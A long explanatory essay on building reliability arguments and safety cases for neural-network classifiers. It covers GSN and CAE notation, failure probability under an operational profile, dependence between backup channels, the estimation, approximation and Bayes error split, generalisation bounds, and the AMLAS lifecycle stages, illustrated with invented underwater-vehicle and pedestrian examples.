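# Reliability Arguments for Deep Neural Networks: Reducing Errors Across the Lifecycle, with Formal Verification and Coverage-Guided Testing as Evidence

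## What a reliability argument for a neural network has to show

A deep neural network is a layered mathematical function whose output depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Developers find the weights by training, in which an algorithm adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs largely match the answers supplied with those examples. A classifier outputs a label. Given an image from an underwater camera, for example, it computes a probability for every label on a fixed list (pipe, gas tank, docking cage) and outputs the most probable one. Most published work on the reliability of such networks assumes that developers freeze the weights before use, so that the same image always gets the same label.

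Some of those labels will be wrong, and these errors can cause harm if a vehicle steers by the labels. The vehicle's makers therefore have to persuade someone else, often a regulator, that it is safe enough. They do so with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) give British nuclear power as an example of an industry where regulations require safety cases. The reliability argument is the part of the safety case meant to show that the network fails rarely enough.

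### Claims, reasoning and evidence

Engineers usually diagram the structure of a safety case. According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), the most widely used notations are the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) now defines its rules. A rectangle represents a goal, GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram represents a strategy, the reasoning that links a claim to the narrower claims beneath it, and a circle represents a solution, a reference to evidence. Other shapes at the side show context, assumptions and justifications.

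In an invented example, a robot submarine inspects pipelines. The top rectangle might read "The classifier is reliable enough to keep the vehicle clear of pipes", with a context box naming the site and the season. The parallelogram below it might read "Argue over each labelling error that could bring the vehicle too close." Two smaller claims follow from this: that the classifier mistakes a pipe for open water in at most 1 image in 10,000, and that the steering software backs away whenever the classifier's confidence is low. A circle under the first claim points to the report of a sea trial, and a circle under the second points to a test log. An oval marked "A" records the assumption that the trial images were typical of the site.

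CAE has fewer parts than GSN. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, from the firm that developed the notation, describes a claim as a statement a reader can judge true or false, an argument as the approach to supporting it, and evidence as a reference to a report or record. The submarine's diagram would look much the same in CAE, except for the oval. GSN defines an assumption as a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Dong and colleagues, who work in CAE, turn an assumption that needs justifying into a side-claim with its own support. This is safer for neural networks, because much of the doubt concerns statements like the one about typical images.

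An argument written in either notation can still be unsound. An engineer who draws a GSN diagram asserts that the smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the larger one, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group leaves it to the reader to decide whether they are. The diagrams also make arguments easy to reuse. An argument pattern is a template of claims, reasoning steps and required evidence that engineers fill in for a particular system, as *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes for the object detector of an automated valet parking system.

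### Why the usual software argument breaks down

For conventional software, much of the evidence in a reliability argument comes from tracing. Reviewers can follow a requirement such as "open the valve above 8 bar" through the design to particular lines of code, checking each step against the one before. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) compares the process set out in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, with how developers build machine-learning components. The standard assumes that someone has completely specified a component's behaviour.

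The upper levels of the chain still apply to a neural network. "Identify pedestrians" is a requirement that traces to the hazard of hitting one, and developers can specify what images the training set must contain and check the set against that specification. They can't trace the requirement any further, because no line of code in the network implements "pedestrian". The training data stand in for the missing lower-level requirements, but they include only some of the inputs the car will encounter. Nor does reproducing the training examples verify the network, since that is what it was trained to do.

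The missing specification may be impossible to write. Salay and colleagues point out that people recognise categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples, and that rules capture them only in part. A partial rule can still help. For example, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so labelling a taller object as a pedestrian is a false alarm. Salay and colleagues also found that about 40% of the 34 techniques the standard lists for individual software units do not apply to a trained model. One of these is the ban on using a variable name for more than one purpose. Techniques that treat the component as a black box, such as testing at boundary values, mostly still apply.

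For a neural network, a failure probability replaces the traced requirement. Engineers have long disputed whether such probabilities mean much for ordinary software, which can in principle be free of faults. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, acknowledge the dispute but hold that probabilities suit machine learning because its uncertainty is inherent. Developers expect a classifier to make some errors from the start, and the safety case has to include the error rate.

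### Failure probability and the operational profile

The failure probability of a network is the probability that it fails on the next randomly arriving input. Its usual abbreviation, pfd, comes from "probability of failure on demand", a demand being one occasion on which the system must respond. For an image classifier a demand is one image. (For a system in continuous control, such as flight software, engineers count failures per hour instead.) The pfd depends on which inputs the network gets wrong and on how often each of them turns up. The operational profile supplies the second ingredient: it is the probability distribution of the inputs that the network will meet in use. Together they give

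$$\text{pfd} \;=\; \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[f_N(x) \neq f(x)\big] \times Op(x)$$

where $f_N(x)$ is the network's label for input $x$, $f(x)$ is the correct label, and $Op(x)$ is the probability that $x$ arrives next. The term in bold is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree, so the sum adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network misclassifies.

For right-or-wrong classification, this sum equals what machine-learning researchers call the generalisation error, the network's error rate over all possible inputs and not just the training examples. Zhao and colleagues build on this equality. A result about how well a network generalises is then also a result about its reliability, provided that both use the same operational profile. Dong and colleagues call the sum pmi, the probability of misclassification per random input.

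A network's pfd can vary greatly with the profile. Suppose that a classifier mislabels 1 in 10,000 clear-water images and 1 in 100 murky ones. Off a coast where 99% of the images are clear, its pfd is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0002. In an estuary where half the images are murky, it is 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.005. The same network, with the same weights, fails about twenty-five times as often in the estuary. An error rate on test images therefore estimates the pfd only if the test set contains each kind of image in the same proportion as in actual use.

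Nobody can compute the sum directly. The images that Dong and colleagues used for their underwater vehicle measure 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, with 256 levels for each colour value. The number of possible images therefore has more than 470,000 digits, and for nearly all of them no one has recorded the correct label or knows the probability. The assessor has to estimate or bound the pfd, and remains unsure of its true value. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain this uncertainty with a coin. Many tosses will reveal how biased the coin is, but they will not predict the next toss. Likewise, more evidence can reduce the doubt about a network's pfd, but whether the network fails on the next image remains a matter of chance. A reliability claim therefore needs a confidence as well as a bound, for instance "95% confidence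 that the pfd is below 0.0001".

### Which failures count, and how few are few enough

The formula treats all wrong labels alike, but for safety purposes the sum should include only dangerous mistakes. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a network that reads a red traffic light as green creates a danger, while its other mistakes affect only performance. The sum over dangerous mistakes can never exceed the generalisation error, so a bound on all errors is also a valid bound on dangerous ones, though it may be stricter than necessary. Comparing networks by overall error, however, can favour the more dangerous one. A network that errs on 1 image in 1,000, always by reading red as green, is less safe than one that errs on 1 in 100 but never makes that mistake. The sum also leaves out some harms. Salay and colleagues mention drivers who stop monitoring the steering because they think the automation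 is more capable than it is.

How small the dangerous part must be depends on the system around the network. Dong and colleagues show how to work this out for a simulated underwater vehicle that has to find and inspect assets such as pipes. They start with properties that the owners care about, such as avoiding collisions and keeping a safe distance from every asset. A team of experts then carries out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), applying guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value" to each flow of data through the system. In the flow from object detection to path planning, misclassification can cause a "wrong value", which could lead to a collision. The team's list of mitigations includes acoustic guidance and a minimum reliability for the classifier. The last step uses a fault tree, a diagram that connects component failures to an accident through AND and OR gates.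 Engineers can use the probabilities of component failures to calculate the risk of the accident, or set a tolerable risk for the accident and divide it among the components.

A simplified fault tree with invented numbers shows how to divide the failure budget. Suppose the operators will tolerate a loss of safe distance in 1 of every 10,000 encounters with a pipe, and the classifier receives one image per encounter. The distance is lost if the thrusters fail, or if the classifier mislabels the pipe and an acoustic rangefinder also misses it. Small probabilities roughly add at an OR gate, so the thrusters might get half the budget, 0.00005, and the joint failure of the classifier and rangefinder the other half. If the rangefinder misses 1 pipe in 100, the classifier can be allowed to mislabel 1 in 200, because 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005.

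The top-level figure is not derived this way. Dong and colleagues found no commonly accepted practice for certifying systems that learn, so they list principles from other fields, such as the French railway rule that a new system be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. They prefer to use average human performance as the standard. For the underwater vehicle, that would mean the performance of human divers and remote operators, but they concede that records of how often these people fail may not exist.

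### Why a backup does not multiply reliability

The rangefinder calculation depended on the unstated assumption that the rangefinder is no more likely to miss a pipe when the classifier has mislabelled it. If silt interferes with both, and the rangefinder misses half of the pipes that the classifier mislabels, the classifier's allowed error rate falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000.

Safety engineers know the problem from systems with two channels, either of which can bring the plant to a safe state. The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has a software system of about 100,000 lines, which had to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 0.001, and a simpler hard-wired system. Littlewood and Rushby explain why the pfds of two such channels cannot simply be multiplied. Some demands are harder than others, and a failure of the first channel is a sign that the present demand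 is hard, which makes the second channel more likely to fail too. If 1 image in 100 is hard, and each channel independently fails on a tenth of the hard images and on no others, each has a pfd of 0.001. Both fail together on 1 image in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the one in a million that multiplication predicts.

*Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) reports talks with engineers who wanted to multiply two channels' failure probabilities, 0.0001 and 0.01, to reach a required one in a million. They trusted that both figures were cautious enough to allow for any dependence between the channels. But the only thing certain in advance is that the pair does no worse than its better channel. An assessor might be 90% sure that two channels, each with a failure probability of 0.001, fail together no more often than independent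 ones would. Before any testing of the pair, that assessor can claim a failure probability of about 0.0001 for it, because in the remaining 10% of cases the channels might always fail together.

The evidence suggests that different neural networks' errors are substantially dependent. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained models of different designs on the same data and compared their errors. On house prices, every pair of models had positively correlated errors. On small photographs, networks of similar design had strongly correlated errors, while two networks with image-specific layers had only weak correlations with the other models. The image models were trained quickly on 2,000 images without aiming for high accuracy, so the sizes of the correlations may not carry over to a finished product. Still, *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that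 standard image networks resemble one another in their mistakes more than human observers do. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two different designs trained on the same image collection shared more errors than a single design trained on two different collections, though the difference was small for silhouettes. When building a second network as a backup, changing the training data is therefore probably a better first step than changing the architecture.

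Backups are still worth having. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) summarises experiments in which using diverse conventional programs improved pfd by one or two orders of magnitude on average, though a particular pair cannot be assumed to match the average. Littlewood and Rushby also recover a form of multiplication for one design, where the second channel is so simple that it may contain no faults at all. If both numbers are known, the pfd of the pair is at most the first channel's pfd times the probability that the second is imperfect. A deep network could hardly be simple enough to serve as the second channel, but it could be the first, with a simple hard-wired check as the second.

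### The pattern of Zhao and colleagues

Zhao and colleagues presented their argument pattern at the SAFECOMP conference in 2020, with part of the funding from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research laboratory. The pattern is drawn in GSN. Its top goal is that the network is sufficiently safe, and the strategy beneath argues over every property that bears on safety. Zhao and colleagues develop one of these properties, reliability, as the goal that the pfd meets a target derived from the wider system, and they leave others, such as interpretability, as an undeveloped goal. They support the reliability goal in two steps. First, an assessor gains some initial confidence in a bound on the error from what the developers did at each stage of the network's life, from collecting data to verifying the trained result. To link these activities to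 the bound, the argument splits the error into three parts. Operating experience then raises the confidence through Bayesian updating, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. The first step is much less finished than the second. Zhao and colleagues work through a single example of it, based on formal verification, and describe the numerical link between the other lifecycle activities and the error as an open challenge, for which expert judgement and records of similar networks seem unavoidable.

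## Splitting a network's error into parts that development can reduce

The split compares the trained network with two classifiers that nobody has built. The first is the best network that the chosen architecture allows. An architecture fixes the number and arrangement of a network's layers but leaves the weights open, so it defines a huge family of possible networks, and some setting of the weights gives the lowest error on the operational profile. The second is the best possible classifier of any kind, which always outputs the label most likely to be correct. Let $G_N$, $G_{\text{arch}}$ and $G^*$ be the generalisation errors of the trained network, the best network of its architecture and the best possible classifier. Subtracting a quantity and adding it back changes nothing, so

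$$G_N \;=\; \underbrace{(G_N - G_{\text{arch}})}_{\text{estimation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(G_{\text{arch}} - G^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{G^*}_{\text{Bayes error}}$$

Suppose a submarine's classifier mislabels 2.0% of the images it receives, the best network of the same architecture would mislabel 0.8%, and the best possible classifier would mislabel 0.3%. The estimation error is then 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 percentage points, the approximation error is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 points, and the Bayes error is 0.3 points. Better training could remove at most 1.2 points. The developers would need a different architecture to get below 0.8%, and no classifier working from the same images could get below 0.3%.

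Estimation error and approximation error are standard terms in learning theory, and *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) defines them in the same way. It also gives variance and bias as their names in statistics, although *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) treats the two pairs as similar but not identical.

The formula for the failure probability assumed one correct label $f(x)$ for every input. This makes the Bayes error zero, because a classifier that computed $f$ would never be wrong. Zhao and colleagues start from the same assumption but allow a Bayes error above zero where the true labels are not deterministic, for example where two people label the same image differently. Reconciling the two requires replacing the single correct label with a probability for each label. If a murky shape is a pipe nine times in ten and a rock otherwise, the best answer is "pipe", and it is wrong a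 tenth of the time.

### Which stage reduces which part

Zhao and colleagues assign each part of the error to a stage of development. Developers estimate the Bayes error, often only implicitly, when they decide whether to use a network and when they collect data. They reduce the approximation error by choosing the model's layers during construction, and they reduce the estimation error when they train the model.

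In this scheme the Bayes error is irreducible. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) repeat the decomposition in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, but call the Bayes error irreducible only during training, and say that developers can reduce it when they collect and prepare data. This is true of data work that changes the problem itself. A sharper camera makes fewer pipes look like rocks, and a clearer labelling rule leaves fewer images on which people disagree. But correcting wrong labels in the training set alone does not change what the vehicle will see or which answers will be right. It reduces the estimation error instead, by helping the network learn.

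Data collection affects the estimation error as well as the part the scheme suggests, so it contributes to two of the three parts. Bottou and Bousquet show in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* that the estimation error typically falls as the number of training examples rises.

Choosing an architecture can also affect two parts, in opposite directions. A larger family of networks usually contains a better network, but the training data may be less able to single it out. Suppose the submarine's developers switch to a larger architecture whose best network would mislabel 0.5% of images instead of 0.8%. The approximation error falls from 0.5 to 0.2 points. But if the trained network now mislabels 2.4%, the estimation error has risen from 1.2 to 1.9 points, and the classifier is worse overall. Developers can't predict from theory how such a change will turn out for very large networks. According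 to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), this trade-off would suggest that some architectures in practical use are too large to learn at all, yet there are signs that such networks need not generalise badly. Developers therefore can't claim in a safety case that their choice of architecture reduces total error until the network has been trained and tested.

### Measuring the parts

The identity holds whatever the two middle numbers are. If the best network of the architecture mislabelled 1.9% of images instead of 0.8%, the estimation error would be 0.1 points and the approximation error 1.6 points, but the total would still be 2.0%. The identity therefore doesn't show that any part is small.

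Testing on labelled images drawn from the operational profile gives an estimate of a network's total error. No similar test exists for the error of the best network of the same architecture, because finding that network would mean comparing all settings of perhaps millions of weights on the true profile. Tests can still give lower bounds on the reducible parts. If a network has a total error of 2.0% and a second training run produces a network of the same architecture with an error of 1.5%, the first network's estimation error is at least 0.5 points. If some other classifier achieves 0.6%, the Bayes error is at most 0.6%, so at least 1.4 points of the 2.0% are avoidable. These bounds help developers decide what to work on next. But a safety case needs to show that the reducible parts are small, and the only upper bound that testing gives on them is the total error.

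Limited data and incomplete optimisation both contribute to the estimation error. Training usually stops before it finds the weights that best fit the training examples, so Bottou and Bousquet add an optimisation error, the difference in error between the network that training delivers and the one that fits the training examples best. If that best-fitting network would mislabel 1.7% of the submarine's images, limited data account for 1.7 − 0.8 = 0.9 of the 1.2 points, and incomplete optimisation accounts for the other 0.3. More images would reduce the 0.9, and longer or better optimisation would reduce the 0.3. Bottou and Bousquet show that when computing time is the limit, a rough search over many examples can produce a better model than an exact search over few. The optimisation error of an individual network can be negative, because the weights that fit the training examples best may fit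 them too closely.

Bottou and Bousquet define all these errors as averages over the random choice of a training set. These averages describe how well a training procedure works in general, but a safety case concerns the one network installed in the vehicle, which may be better or worse than average.

All the terms also depend on the operational profile. The earlier classifier had a failure probability of about 0.0002 off the coast, where 1% of the images are murky, and 0.005 in the estuary, where half are. If the best possible classifier would mislabel no clear images and 4 in 1,000 murky ones, the Bayes error is 0.00004 off the coast, a fifth of the total, and 0.002 in the estuary, two-fifths of the total. The best network of the architecture may also differ between the two places, because any network from a limited family is a compromise between kinds of image, and the best compromise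 depends on how common each kind is. If the profile changes after deployment, the figures for the three parts are therefore out of date, even though the weights are the same.

### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory also offers formulas that turn a network's performance on its training data into an upper bound on its error in use. The classical formulas help little with deep networks. For simple linear models, Bottou and Bousquet cite a bound on the average estimation error that is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $n$ the number of training examples. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 25.6 million weights and was trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. For these numbers, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 4.5, so a bound of this form would probably exceed 100%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can be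 higher than 100%.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, obtained error bounds below 100% for 30 ImageNet classifiers, the largest with about 645 million weights. Their method divides the input space into regions by choosing centre points, 200 in the main experiment, and assigning each image to the nearest one. The bound is the network's error on the training images plus a penalty calculated from the number of training images in each region, the total number of training images and the required confidence, which was 95%.

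| Network | Error on training images | Error on test images | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first version | 13.1% | 23.9% | 39.6% |
| Large vision transformer (ViT-L/16), first version | 3.5% | 20.3% | 30.0% |

The table shows results for the best of the three ways of choosing regions that Than and Phan tried. Across all the networks and all three ways, the bounds ranged from about 30% to 56%, against test errors of about 12% to 30%. The penalty is 26.5 percentage points in both rows because its formula contains nothing specific to the network. A network that made no mistakes on the training images would still have a bound of 26.5%, thousands of times too high for a target such as 1 failure in 10,000.

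Than and Phan calculate that, with a suitable number of regions, the penalty falls roughly with the fourth root of the number of images, so reducing it tenfold would take about ten thousand times as many. The bound is vacuous below about 10,000 images. The method also assumes that the images are drawn independently from a single distribution and that the analyst chose the regions without using the trained network or its training set. For a safety case, that distribution would have to be the operational profile.

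An ordinary test gives a much tighter bound on the error. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images set aside from training. With a test on that many independent images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages, gives 95% confidence that the true error is at most about half a percentage point above the measured one. For the vision transformer, this gives a bound of about 21% instead of 30%, provided that nobody used the same images to choose or tune the network. Than and Phan used the same images to place the centre points for their best results. That step doesn't need labels, so their method makes most sense where labelling is the main expense.

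Much other recent work uses PAC-Bayes bounds. The analyst first fixes a probability distribution over possible networks, without using the data that will produce the bound. Training leads to a second distribution, and the penalty grows with the distance between the two. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) derives tighter bounds of this kind, but notes that the best ones for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from a separate test set. Many of the bounds also apply to a modified network, such as a compressed copy or one with randomly drawn weights. Than and Phan object that a guarantee for the modified network may provide little information about the original, which is the one a vehicle would use.

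*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies such bounds to language models that judge safety. It compares six formulas and finds that the choice of formula alone makes a measurable difference, with the generalised Catoni bound giving the tightest results. For a safety case, the recent bounds have the same drawback as testing, because they limit the total error but don't show how much of it comes from each stage of development.

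### Estimating the Bayes error

Researchers have tried to estimate the Bayes error separately. With two labels, say "pipe" and "not a pipe", it is

$$G^* \;=\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min\{\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x)\}\big]$$

where $\eta(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows a pipe, and the average runs over the operational profile. For several labels, the Bayes error is 1 minus the average probability of the most likely label. *BOLT* (2025) notes that this is hard to compute for inputs with many dimensions even when all the probabilities are known. In practice they are not.

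One approach estimates the Bayes error from labelled examples. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested several estimators on artificial two-class problems with a known Bayes error, running 2,500 simulations per scenario. The most accurate estimator labels each example according to its nearest neighbours and derives limits on the Bayes error from the resulting mistakes. It needed at least 1,000 examples of each class to bring the range of its 95% confidence bounds below 5 percentage points, and 2,500 when each example consisted of only four numbers, compared with 196,608 in each of the underwater vehicle's images.

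Another approach avoids this difficulty by using only labels. Many people label each image, and the share who choose "pipe" estimates $\eta(x)$. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) examined this method in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, which they sorted into animals and everything else. About 50 people had labelled each of 10,000 test images. The resulting estimate of the Bayes error exceeded the 0.05% error measured for an existing vision transformer, although no classifier's true error can be lower than the Bayes error.

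Ushio and colleagues trace the problem to how the images were labeled. The original labels came from searching the internet for photographs by category, before the photographs were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The 50 people saw only the shrunken versions and were less sure. To correct for this, the researchers used isotonic calibration, which adjusts the shares to agree better with the original labels while keeping the images in the same order, from least to most likely to show an animal. The corrected estimates were far more plausible. However, the method relies on that order being right, and probabilities can agree with the labels overall and still give a wrong estimate. If half the images show animals and a calibration method assigns every image a probability of 0.5, those probabilities match the overall frequency perfectly, but the estimated Bayes error would be 50% even if every image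 were easy to classify.

Even without this distortion, 50 votes per image are too few for a safety case. Ushio and colleagues prove that such estimates are too low on average, and that for CIFAR-10 the shortfall is at most 0.276 percentage points. This limit is far below the previous one of 55.7 points, but it is still more than five times the vision transformer's entire error. Their results also cover only two labels.

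Rough estimates like these are still somewhat useful at the start of a project. If the Bayes error appears to be about 3% and the system needs 0.01%, the developers should improve the sensor or give the network an easier task before they spend money on training. But when the requirement is that strict, current methods can't show that a network is close to the best achievable error.

### Possible perfection

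If nobody can measure the reducible parts, an assessor might instead argue that they are zero, an idea that comes from conventional software. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, starts from a puzzle in the DO-178B guidelines for aircraft software. They list 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major" and 65 where it would be "hazardous". At the level of the whole aircraft, these categories correspond to failure probabilities of roughly 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per hour. Eight extra objectives therefore correspond to a hundredfold reduction, although none of them measures a failure rate. Testing could not easily provide that measurement, since Rushby considers it feasible to measure rates only down to about 1 in 10,000.

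The solution, which Rushby credits to Littlewood, is that the objectives are evidence of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby call software perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. This is different from being correct, which means meeting written requirements that may themselves be wrong. An assessor who doubts that a program is perfect can still give a probability that it is, and that probability limits the chance of failure:

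$$P(\text{fails}) \;=\; P(\text{fails} \mid \text{perfect})\,P(\text{perfect}) + P(\text{fails} \mid \text{imperfect})\,P(\text{imperfect}) \;\le\; P(\text{imperfect})$$

The first product is zero, because perfect software does not fail, and the second is largest if imperfect software always fails. So an assessor who is 99.9% sure that a program is perfect can claim a failure probability of at most 0.001. Rushby interprets the probability of perfection as the share of perfect programs among all those that similar developers might have written for the same task by similar methods. For the very simple backup channels that Littlewood and Rushby have in mind, evidence of perfection could include a formal specification and a proof that the program satisfies it.

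Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2020. They write that the ultimate goal of all lifecycle activities is to reduce the estimation and approximation errors to zero, and that an assessor may have some confidence that both have reached zero. They cite research on finding globally optimised networks as support. If "globally optimised" means having the best possible fit to the training data, this removes only the optimisation error. The error from limited data remains, as does any shortcoming of the architecture.

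A perfect program has a failure probability of zero, but a network that is perfect in the 2020 sense still has the Bayes error, which is 0.3% in the submarine example, or about 1 image in 330. That network would miss a target of 1 in 10,000 even with both reducible errors at zero. To use a claim of perfection in a calculation, the assessor would also need a figure for the Bayes error.

Three years later, Bensalem and colleagues, including Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, concluded that a perfect or possibly perfect model is unlikely to exist for any real-world application, because failures are too easy to find. They report no experiment on this point, but the reasoning is strong. If a network mislabels even one image that could occur in use and whose correct label is not in doubt, it is worse than the best possible classifier, so at least one of its reducible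 errors is above zero. They still name zero as the ultimate goal for all three errors, which makes sense only as a direction for development. They also consider ultra-high reliability unlikely for machine-learning models, because the models lack specifications and the learning process is complex.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) take a similar position on networks in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They consider it infeasible to understand AI components as thoroughly as classical assurance requires, and recommend guarding them with simpler systems that engineers can assure by conventional means. An assessor who wants to make a claim about the network itself can still use prior confidence that its failure probability is below some small nonzero figure, which Zhao and colleagues also allow for. One known failure does not refute such a claim, but the assessor needs evidence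 for the figure.

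## Evidence from data, design, training and deployment

Before a network has an operating record, an assessor's confidence that its failure probability is small has to come from what the developers did and measured. The fullest published method for organising this evidence is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), developed at the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in an argument pattern drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The method was written mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use.

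Stage-by-stage arguments date back to at least 2018, when Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg drew a GSN argument in *nn-dependability-kit* with separate goals for data preparation, training, testing and operation. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveyed the properties that each stage should achieve, such as data that is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Calinescu and Paterson later helped to write AMLAS, which keeps those four data properties and specifies the records that developers must produce.

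### The six stages of AMLAS

| Stage | What can go wrong | Main records | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Engineers give the network the wrong task | Safety requirements for the component; descriptions of the system and its environment | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The intent gets lost when developers restate it in measurable terms | Machine-learning safety requirements; results of validating them | The restated requirements are a valid version of the originals |
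| 3. Data | Conditions are missing, or labels are wrong | Data requirements; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | The architecture is unsuitable, or the network fits its training data too closely | Development log; internal test results | The development of the network was sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The network fails on inputs its developers never tried | Verification results; verification log | The network meets each requirement |
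| 6. Deployment | The hardware, sensors or surroundings differ from those the developers assumed | Integration test results; log of erroneous behaviour | The requirements still hold inside the complete system |

A poor result at one stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. The top claim also depends on the safety requirements, including the tolerable risk, which AMLAS takes from the engineers responsible for the whole system. The pattern includes the assumption that these engineers identified the requirements correctly. A target such as 1 failure in 10,000 therefore has to come from a system-level analysis, like the fault tree for the underwater vehicle.

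### Tracing a pedestrian requirement

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate several of the stages with a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. When the car is 50 metres away, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. This requirement would apply to any detector, with or without a neural network.

In stage 2 the developers restate the requirement in terms measurable in an image. The detector draws a bounding box, a rectangle around each pedestrian it finds, and no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. The detector must also locate the specified feature within 5 pixels of its true position, and report anyone present in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Two robustness requirements extend these requirements to all the lighting conditions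 the car will meet and to people in any pose.

Each restatement can lose part of the original intent, so AMLAS requires developers to validate the new requirements, usually through expert review or simulation. The box rule covers only the boxes that the detector produces, so a detector that never produced any would satisfy it. The accuracy requirement partly addresses this, but if pedestrians appear in only 5% of frames, a detector that always reports an empty crossing is right 95% of the time and still passes. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, and separate limits on missed pedestrians and false alarms would fix the problem here. The new requirements also omit the 50-metre distance, which matters because, for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of 5 pixels is 25 centimetres at 50 metres but only 5 centimetres at 10 metres.

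The same distance should appear in stage 3 as a requirement for images of pedestrians 50 metres away. The guidance also requires the camera to be positioned as it will be on the finished vehicle, and the images to include sunlight, cloud, rural roads lit by headlights and streets lit by lamps. Labellers must record each pedestrian's position as the point of the body closest to the roadway, which gives them a consistent rule for partly hidden people. The developers might use JAAD, a public collection of pedestrian images. It has extensive labels and shows pedestrians in many poses, but its range of crossings is limited, so the developers would have to justify using it for the crossings the car will encounter.

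In stage 4, the developers check candidate networks against the requirements on images they did not use in training. In stage 5, people sufficiently independent of the developers repeat the check on images the developers have never seen, perhaps with increasing blur to imitate dirt on the lens. In stage 6, the engineers install the detector in the car and test the complete system against the original requirement.

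Salay and colleagues found that conventional tracing from requirements to code stops at the training data. With AMLAS, a reviewer can trace the 50-metre requirement to a set of images, a labelling rule and a test result, but still not to any particular weights.

### What the data must contain

Gaps in the data mainly raise the estimation error, because the network has little data to learn from for the missing conditions. Under AMLAS, developers address this by writing requirements for the data before collecting it, then checking the finished datasets against them.

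Relevance means that the samples match the setting where the network will be used. A team building a diagnostic system for British hospitals might accept only X-rays from the types of machine used there, since other machines may process images differently. Completeness means that the samples cover the ways inputs vary. For a system that recognises 43 road signs, Hawkins and colleagues consider seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might show that the samples include no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Hawkins and colleagues concede that most practical systems cannot cover everything, so developers have to record the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

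Cheng and colleagues offer a more achievable target, which is to include every pair of conditions, such as rain with a left-hand bend, rather than every full combination. They describe motorway scenes by weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface, which gives 72 combinations but only 57 pairs. Six photographs of one place near Munich cover six of the combinations (8.3%) and 32 of the pairs. Their tool suggests that the most useful next photograph would show a cloudy night in the inner lane on a dry right-hand bend, which would add seven pairs. With 40 categories of two options each, there are about a trillion combinations but only 3,120 pairs. However, a set that contains every pair can still lack a particular combination of three conditions, such as a rainy night on a left-hand bend.

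Balance is about how many samples there are of each kind. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. If such a model makes more mistakes on women, its error rate will be higher in a hospital where half the patients are women, just as the underwater classifier's was in the murkier estuary.

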